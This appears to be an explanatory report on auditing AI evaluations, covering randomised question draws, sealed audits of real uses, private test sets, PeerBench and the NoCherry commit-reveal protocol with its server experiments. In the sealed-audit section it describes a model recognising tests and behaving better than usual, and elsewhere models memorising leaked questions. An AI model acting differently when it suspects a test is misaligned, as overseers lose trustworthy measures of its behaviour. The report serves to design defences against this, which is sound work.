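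2. After the lottery, anyone can run the generator and get the same questions.
3. The developer runs the model on all of them once, keeps the outputs and reports the results.
4. Each auditor checks the report by judging a small number of the answers again.

The number of questions, *m*, must be at least

*m* ≥ 8 ln(2*k*/*δ*) / *g*²

Here *k* is the number of claims the set must support, such as one about accuracy and another about harmful answers, and *δ* is the acceptable chance that the set misrepresents any of them. The gap, *g*, is the difference between the error auditors will tolerate in a claim and the error they want to catch. If they tolerate no error but only need to catch claims that are off by more than ten points, *g* is 0.1. With that gap and a *δ* of 5%, the set needs 2,952 questions for one claim but only 4,794 for ten, because the same outputs can support all of them.

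The auditor has much less to do than the developer. In the simplest version, the developer reports a result for every question and the auditor rechecks some at random. If the claim is off by more than ten points but the reported results appear to support it, more than 2.5% of those results must be false, assuming the set is representative. By this report's arithmetic, 119 random rechecks will then find at least one false result 95% of the time. To catch errors of more than five points, the developer must run four times as many questions, but the auditor needs only twice as many rechecks. The more elaborate versions mainly reduce how much data the two sides exchange.

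All this depends on the model staying fixed. The questions are public after the lottery, so a developer that could still change the model could train it on them all. Many auditors can reuse the set to check the same model, but not to test the developer's next one. Couteau and colleagues assume that the model doesn't change and leave enforcing this to other work. The developer could publish a commitment to the model's weights, though auditors would still need evidence that the answers came from those weights. The developer must also be unable to predict which answers an auditor will recheck, so those choices need fresh random numbers that are still secret when the developer reports.

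The two sides may also judge answers differently, especially when people decide whether an answer is harmful. Couteau and colleagues show that twice the average disagreement must be subtracted from the gap. If the average disagreement is three points, a ten-point gap shrinks to four, and the developer's work grows roughly sixfold.

A valid result also covers only the kind of questions that the generator produces. If the generated questions differ from real ones by at most 1% in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), a claim about all users can be off by at most one extra percentage point. But for a group that makes up 10% of the generated cases, the extra error could be as much as 22 points. The proposed checks do not measure how realistic the generator is. If the generator picks questions from a small public bank, a model that has memorised the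 bank will get a valid perfect score.

### Auditing real uses under seal

A model may also recognise that it is taking a test and behave better than usual. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a "sealed audit", which examines real uses of an AI system so that there is no test to recognise:

1. The parties fix the system's configuration, including the model version, prompts and tools, and the failure rate it must stay below.
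2. The auditor randomly selects, for example, 400 of the next 100,000 uses by number. Before the first use, the auditor publishes a commitment to the list.
3. The system handles all 100,000 uses without knowing which are on the list.
4. An independent judge decides afterwards whether the system failed in each of the 400.
5. The auditor reveals the list, and anyone can check it against the commitment.

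The system cannot detect from its inputs whether a particular use is on the list, so it is no less likely to fail in the audited uses than in the others. On average, the failure rate in the sample therefore equals the true rate, though it may be too high or too low in any one audit. The auditor certifies the system only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is within the agreed limit. The chance of certifying a system whose true failure rate is at or above the limit is then at most *α*, which the parties choose beforehand. With a limit of 5%, an *α* of 2.5% and a sample of 400, the system can fail at most 11 times and still be certified.

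deVadoss compared this with an ordinary test for a system that fails 6% of the time but cuts its failures by 60% whenever it recognises a test. If it always recognises the test, it passes 74% of the time, and if it recognises half of the test cases, it passes 8.7% of the time. In a sealed audit it passes only 0.2% of the time. These are calculations, and deVadoss did not test the method on a real AI system.

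Under the 2.5% limit, a system that meets the standard can still fail the audit. For example, a system with a true failure rate of 4% would pass an audit of 400 uses only about 12% of the time. The developer could ask for a larger sample.

Overall failure rates can also hide failures that affect a small group. In one of deVadoss's examples, the system fails 15% of the time for 1% of its uses and 2% of the time for the rest. An audit of 400 uses would certify it 85% of the time, since only about four of them would come from that group. The auditor would need about 312 of the group's uses to have a good chance of certifying an acceptable system for that group separately, and a simple random sample would need 31,200 uses to contain that many. A stratified draw could take the 312 directly, if the auditor can identify the group and commits in advance to positions within it.

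The audit fails if the developer controls the judge, or if the system can detect which uses the judge is preparing to examine. The auditor must also keep the list secret. The commitment proves that the auditor didn't change the list, but not that the auditor chose it at random. To prove that the choice was random, the auditor could commit to a secret string and combine it with a beacon value published after the commitment but before the first use, as in the draws for chips.

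Because users supply the questions, there is no bank that could leak or lose its value through reuse. But somebody has to read what real users asked, and the audit can begin only once people are using the system. That is too late to learn whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, so developers will still need tests before release.

### What developers should report

Developers often choose the questions for pre-release tests themselves, and readers have to rely on what the developers report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. At a minimum, a developer should state how many different questions the model answered. If the questions came from a longer test, the developer must also state, for full credit, how long the original test was and how the developer chose the subset, for example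 at random or to meet certain criteria.

McCaslin and colleagues explain that the choice of subset affects what a score means. An unusually difficult subset may make a capable model look weak. A narrower subset may be more relevant to a particular threat. They also point out that OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions of a laboratory test called ProtocolQA into open-ended ones for its o3 model. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can't compare the scores properly unless they know about the change.

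The STREAM standard covers what developers disclose about their tests, not how good the tests are. A developer can satisfy the rule on subsets by writing that it drew 200 of 10,000 questions at random, without giving readers any way to check the draw. Under the standard, the developer should also report how many times it ran the test, which would reveal repeated draws if the report were honest.

Repeated draws could change a safety judgement. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a low score suggests that the model is safe, so a dishonest developer would draw several subsets and report the lowest score. One of STREAM's illustrative examples treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model that truly scores 62% would fall below that threshold in about a quarter of random draws of 200 questions. With five draws, the chance that at least one falls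 below it is about 77%. As in chip audits, the remedy is to count only one draw, announced in advance.

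## Checking a private test set from a revealed sample

A random draw can also decide which questions the owner of a secret test must show to outsiders. The owner is then the holder, and the inspector wants to know whether the questions are good. The answer key may contain mistakes, some questions may have two defensible answers, or a test advertised as chemistry may be mostly arithmetic.

Test owners keep questions secret because models train on published ones, but researchers can leak a test by running it on a commercial chatbot. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way, totaling about 4.7 million items from 263 tests. Translating a leaked test may not help, because a model that has learned the answers in English can sometimes use them in another language.

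Couteau and colleagues avoid the problem by using a lottery to create the questions only after the model is fixed, but this requires a program that can write the questions. If experts have to write them by hand, someone has to keep the questions secret until the test.

When a test set is secret, outsiders have only the owner's word that it is sound. The owner may have hired careless writers. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benchmarking is Broken* that a test's creators may also collude with a developer to favour its models.

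Publishing a few questions from a private test set doesn't help outsiders judge the rest if the owner chooses which ones to publish. An owner with 1,000 questions can find 100 good ones even if the other 900 are worthless. If the 100 are a random sample instead, they are evidence about the 900 that stay secret.

### TRUCE and the auditor's own draw

Rajore and colleagues, at Microsoft Research India, built TRUCE, a system that offers several ways to test a model without giving its developer the questions or giving the test's owner the model. The two parties can send the model and the questions to a third party they both trust, or to a sealed part of a computer that even its operator can't look into. With a language model of seven billion parameters, the sealed hardware added about 1% to the time per question. A purely cryptographic method took about 12 seconds per question instead of a twentieth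 of a second, and sent 199 terabytes between the parties' computers for a test of 5,153 questions. The sealed hardware is much faster, but both parties have to trust the chip.

None of this shows whether the questions are good, so Rajore and colleagues added an audit. The auditor picks question numbers at random, the owner hands over those questions, and the auditor judges each one good or bad. If all 100 questions in a sample are good, the auditor declares that at least 95% of the test is good. A large test in which 5% or more of the questions are bad would pass less than 0.6% of the time.

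The rule is hard on honest owners, because a large test usually contains a few mistakes. If 1% of the questions are flawed, the test has a 37% chance of passing. Allowing one flawed question in the sample would double that to 74%, but it would raise the chance of passing a test with 5% flawed questions from 0.6% to 3.7%.

The simplest version trusts the owner not to write better questions after learning which numbers were drawn. In case the owner might do this, Rajore and colleagues have it commit to every question before the auditor draws. The owner could still show the auditor one set of questions and test models on another. To prevent this, the owner gives auditors and developers the same commitment and later proves that the questions it used match it. Sealed hardware can check the match itself, while the cryptographic method requires the owner to supply a zero-knowledge proof.

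TRUCE can also run an auditor's program over the whole test and disclose only the result. Such a program could count duplicate questions without revealing any of them, but its author has to know what to look for.

As Karamuk and colleagues point out, the auditor in TRUCE supplies the random numbers, so third parties can't check the selection. Anyone who doubts the auditor has to draw another sample, and every new sample uses up questions. If ten auditors each drew 100 questions from the same 1,000, they would see about 650 different questions in total. With a public draw, all ten could rely on the same 100 questions.

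### PeerBench and tests that expire

Wohnig and colleagues want AI tests to work more like supervised exams for people, with secret questions, the same sealed conditions for every model, and a regular supply of new questions. They describe a prototype called PeerBench, in which many contributors write the tests:

1. A contributor writes a set of questions and a program to score the answers, and commits to both.
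2. The contributor puts the questions to the registered models and records their answers.
3. At least three reviewers see a small random part of the set and rate its quality. They also rerun the scoring to check the reported results.
4. When the set retires, PeerBench publishes all of it, including the models' answers and the reviews. Anyone can then check it against the commitment.

The random sample therefore only has to support the test's credibility until the whole set becomes public. Reviewers see the sampled questions as images, which makes them harder to copy, though a reviewer could still photograph the screen. Wohnig and colleagues say that a public source of randomness chooses the sample, but they don't name the source or describe the steps of the draw.

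Reviewers may also agree with one another too readily. They can see the other reviews of the same test, and their reputations depend on how closely their ratings match the final consensus. If only one reviewer notices an error in the answer key, reporting it could hurt that reviewer's reputation. Publishing the full test later gives others a chance to find the mistake, but by then people may have relied on the scores for months.

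Retiring questions requires a steady supply of new ones, and the prototype does not fully prevent leaks before questions are retired. It tests each new model immediately on the current questions, which the same developer may have recorded when an earlier model was tested on them. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge this and write that the fairest test would be written before any of the models came out, given to all of them at once and never used again. That would demand a lot from question writers and make it harder to compare models from different rounds.

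### How NoCherry makes the draw

NoCherry supplies the audit step that PeerBench only sketched. Two of its three authors, Glinka and Wolff, also worked on the PeerBench paper. Suppose an owner has 1,000 questions and agrees to reveal 10% of them:

1. The owner hashes each question, joins the hash to a secret random string called a salt, and hashes the two together.
2. It lists the 1,000 salted hashes in a commitment, which also states how many questions there are, what share it will reveal, and which beacon value is current. The number of that value is the anchor round. The owner signs the commitment.
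3. It sends the commitment to several servers run by independent organisations. Each server checks the signature, notes the time, and refuses the commitment if it has arrived too late.
4. The beacon value two rounds after the anchor round determines which questions the owner must reveal.
5. Each server returns a signed receipt with the commitment, its time of arrival, the beacon value and the list of selected questions.
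6. The owner reveals the selected questions and their salts. Anyone who has these and a receipt can hash the questions, repeat the selection and check that everything matches.

The servers never receive a question that the owner hasn't revealed. Because of the salts, a developer who suspects that a certain textbook problem is in the test can't confirm it by hashing the problem and looking for a match in the list.

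NoCherry uses the drand beacon, which publishes a value every three seconds. If the anchor value appears at noon and the owner signs one second later, the value that selects the questions will appear at six seconds past noon. Servers must refuse any commitment that arrives less than about a second before that, so the owner has about four seconds after signing to reach them all.

The owner can draw exactly 100 of the 1,000 questions, or give each question a separate 10% chance of being drawn, so that the total varies around 100. The fixed number is safer for small sets. If half of 100 questions are bad and the owner reveals 1%, drawing exactly one question finds a bad one 50% of the time. Giving each question a 1% chance finds a bad one only 39.5% of the time, because often no questions are drawn.

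NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Service Specification*, an early draft, had no salts and no anchor. Each server used the next beacon value after the commitment arrived, and a receipt from any one server was enough. An owner could therefore have sent the same commitment to five servers, three seconds apart, collected five different samples and published the one it liked. With the anchor, the owner signs the round number in advance, and every server that accepts the commitment has to use the same beacon value.

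The protocol rests on five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Nobody can find a different question with the same hash | Swapping a question after the draw |
| Nobody can forge a digital signature | Registering a list in another owner's name, or inventing a receipt |
| Too few beacon operators collude to calculate values early | Building a list around a draw known in advance |
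| At least one required server reports arrival times honestly, and its clock is right to within a second | Registering a list after the draw under an earlier time |
| The hash that makes the selection behaves like a random number | Building a list so that some questions are less likely to come up |

The fourth assumption is the most vulnerable because it depends on the conduct of a few named organisations. Karamuk and colleagues give no limit on how far a server could backdate a commitment, although the early draft claimed a maximum of about three seconds. They also warn that a reader can't detect a false arrival time from a single receipt. Readers of the audit therefore choose the required servers beforehand and demand a receipt from every one, so the owner would have to corrupt them all to backdate a commitment.

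An outside timestamping service could prove that the list existed before the draw, but Karamuk and colleagues leave this to future work. Holding the draw a day after the commitment would also help, because the owner could publish the commitment's hash widely in the meantime.

### One commitment per name

Even with the anchor, an owner could redraw the sample by registering several versions of its list. To block this, NoCherry gives each audit a name made up of the owner's public key, a series title, and a number within the series. A server may register only one commitment under each name, and must keep refusing others even after deleting the first from its records.

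Suppose readers have agreed on a name and three required servers, of which only the second is honest. The owner registers one version of its list with all three, then tries to register another version under the same name. The two dishonest servers accept it, but the honest one refuses, so the new version can never get all three receipts. If the owner instead sends different versions to different servers, no version gets all three receipts.

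The servers' records also stop an owner from abandoning a bad draw by withholding the receipts and blaming a technical fault. After the draw, readers ask every required server what the owner registered under the agreed name. If any server has a commitment signed by the owner, the owner must complete that audit or fail it. A dishonest server can't invent a commitment, because it can't forge the owner's signature.

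Readers may accept a new name only if every required server replies and none lists the old one. They must also ask before the servers delete the commitments, which the early draft would normally have them do after a month.

If one server is down when an honest owner registers, but the other servers accept the registration, the name is taken and the receipts are incomplete, so the audit fails. Adding servers makes it more likely that at least one is honest, but also that at least one is down. With five required servers, each down 1% of the time and independently of the others, about 5% of audits of honest owners would fail.

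Owners may also have good reason to commit the same data more than once. The project page NoCherry suggests this for a single file, such as a report the owner wants to expose to regular random audits. With a 10% chance of selection each time, the file is more than 90% likely to be selected at least once in 22 commitments. But readers can rely on those odds only if the commitments are numbered in a named series. Otherwise, the owner could leave out any commitment in which the file was selected.

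### Three servers and a live beacon

Karamuk and colleagues tested the anchor with three servers on a local test system and real drand values. In each trial they sent one commitment to all three, spacing out the arrivals by up to three seconds. They first let each server use the next beacon value after the commitment arrived, as in the early draft, and then repeated the trials with an anchor:

| Time between first and last arrival | Trials in which servers used different values, without an anchor | Submissions accepted with an anchor from the owner's clock |
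|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 0.5 seconds | 7 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 1 second | 19 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 1.5 seconds | 30 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 2 seconds | 42 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 2.5 seconds | 53 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| 3 seconds | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

Without an anchor, the servers disagreed whenever a new beacon value appeared between the first and last arrivals. Because values appear every three seconds, a gap of one second should cause a disagreement about a third of the time. In 208 of the 211 trials where the servers disagreed, the two values selected different items.

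In the trials with an anchor, the servers accepted 807 of 1,890 submissions. All 807 used the correct beacon value, and no two accepting servers disagreed. This shows only that the software follows its own rule, because any server that follows the rule has to use that value. The refusals are more informative about how the protocol might work in practice.

Of the 1,083 refusals, 1,006 came from trials in which the researchers deliberately waited one to six seconds after choosing an anchor. Those refusals were correct, because the selecting value was already public or about to become public.

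Another 63 refusals happened because the owner's software requested the latest value from a public relay, a server that passes on beacon values, and the relay was behind. In 57 of 490 such requests, the relay returned a value so old that no server could have accepted it as an anchor. When the software relied on the relay, 70% of the submissions sent without a deliberate wait were accepted. This rose to 97% when the software also checked its own clock and used the later of the two rounds. The remaining 14 refusals were among these submissions, all with gaps of 2.5 or 3 seconds between servers.

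The 97% figure overstates how often an audit would succeed, because under the name rule an audit needs a receipt from every required server. By that standard, 126 of the 140 trials using the clock succeeded (90%), compared with 39 of the 70 that relied on the relay (56%). In each of the 14 clock failures, two servers accepted and the third refused. All 100 trials with gaps of up to two seconds succeeded.

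Karamuk and colleagues note that using a later beacon value would give submissions more time to arrive. Half of the receipts in the clock-based trials came back within 4.2 seconds, but the owner of a test set hardly needs an answer that quickly. Waiting a few minutes would probably remove most of these failures and barely delay the audit.

The calculations take far less time than people will need to read the questions. On a laptop, checking the receipt for a list of 100,000 items took 0.12 seconds when the number to reveal was fixed and 0.24 seconds when each item had its own chance of being revealed. Checking 10,000 revealed items against their commitments took less than half a second. The list needs about 67 bytes per item, or 6.7 megabytes.

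The experiments did not measure delays between servers in different countries, or clocks that drift apart. They also used an earlier version of the software's data format, though with the same anchor rule. Nobody has used the current version for a real audit. The developers plan to try it on a shared test of video models, in which invited institutions each keep their own questions.

### Questions left off the list

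Like a chip audit, NoCherry can't detect items left off the list, so an owner with 1,000 questions could omit the worst 200 and still use them on models. TRUCE's solution would work here too: the owner would prove that every question put to a model came from the committed list. Publishing the whole test when it retires, as PeerBench does, would also expose the missing questions, but only after the test had been used.

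An owner can also pad the list with questions that it never intends to use. If 50 of its 500 questions are flawed, a random sample of 50 will include at least one flawed question 99.6% of the time. If the owner adds 4,500 easy questions without flaws, the chance falls to about 40%. NoCherry sets a percentage to reveal instead of a fixed number, so the sample would grow from 50 to 500 and would still almost certainly include a flawed question. But reviewers would then have ten times as much to read, and most of those questions would never be used in a test. Requiring the owner to use the whole committed list would work better.

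### When the owner refuses

An owner that dislikes a selected question can refuse to reveal it. The project page calls revealing optional, since the software can't force anyone to publish. The later paper treats a missing question as a failure. This rule also catches an owner that committed to hashes of questions it had not yet written, because it will have nothing to reveal if one of them is selected.

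Financial auditors have a similar rule. Under the Australian standard published by AUASB, an auditor who can't examine a selected item by the planned method or a suitable alternative must count it as an error. The auditor may choose a replacement only if the check doesn't apply to that item. An older rule from PCAOB, the American audit regulator, allowed more judgement, since auditors did not have to pursue missing items if they would reach the same conclusion even if all of those items were wrong. A test's owner could benefit from the American approach if readers had agreed beforehand to tolerate, for example, two flawed questions in 100, but any missing question would have to count towards that limit.

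Some questions, such as those about making a pathogen, are dangerous to publish. The owner could show these to approved reviewers only, and publish only their hashes and salts. Outsiders could still check that the reviewers received the right entries, but would have to trust the reviewers to confirm that the text matched the hashes and to judge its quality. Karamuk and colleagues say only that audits of sensitive data will need rules for handling it.

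### Bad questions that reviewers don't see

Revealing 10% of a test is a poor way to find rare mistakes, but missing them matters less than it does for chips. One wrong answer in the key to a 1,000-question test changes a model's score by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Fifty bad questions could change it by five points, but the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them.

A few bad questions can matter more when readers care about one small part of the test. If 20 of the 1,000 questions cover biological weapons, a 10% sample will contain two of them on average, but about 12% of the time it will contain none. The owner could commit to those 20 as a separate named list and reveal a larger share of them.

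Reviewers also have to recognise a bad question when they read it. A PCAOB auditing standard warns that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a serious error, for example by using the wrong procedure. Similarly, a reviewer may miss a wrong answer to an advanced mathematics problem unless they solve the problem independently.

Reviewers who find nothing wrong with any single question may still miss that the test as a whole is unfair. Wohnig and colleagues imagine two models that can each solve half of all tasks. If the test consists only of tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first scores 100% and the second zero. They propose publishing statistics on the topics and difficulty of each test, and having people from several institutions take turns overseeing it. Reviewers can check those statistics against a random sample. If 30% of the questions are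 about chemistry, as the owner claims, a random sample of 100 would almost never contain ten or fewer chemistry questions. But to detect a test built around one model's strengths, reviewers would also need to know how the owner chose the questions.

### False names

Anyone can create a new signing key for free. An owner could register its list under 20 keys, wait for the draws, and give readers only the key whose sample looks best. The name rule does not protect readers who accept whatever key the owner presents, so they need to know the key beforehand and who controls it. In the planned video test, each institution has one invited account and can't easily pretend to be several.

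Five servers with different names may all belong to the owner, who could then backdate a commitment as easily as with one. Readers therefore have to choose which servers are required. It seems sensible to include at least one run by an organisation that would lose from a flattering result, such as a competing test maker.

### What each audit uses up

Every audit reveals questions that the owner wanted to keep secret. If each audit reveals a new random 10% of the same set, about 65% will be public after ten audits. Karamuk and colleagues suggest drawing on statistical research into how often researchers can reuse hidden data before results become unreliable. They don't calculate how many audits a private test can undergo before it stops being useful.

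The simplest way to preserve secrecy is to audit each version of a test only once. The audit doesn't need repeating, because anyone can check the published result for years afterwards, even if the servers have closed. An owner that adds 200 new questions could commit to those separately and reveal 20 of them, without exposing any more of the old ones.

The owner should stop using the revealed questions for scoring, but can still use them to look for contamination by comparing a later model's results on the revealed and secret questions. Because the revealed questions were chosen at random, the two groups should be about equally difficult, which is harder to ensure when the owner writes new questions for the comparison.
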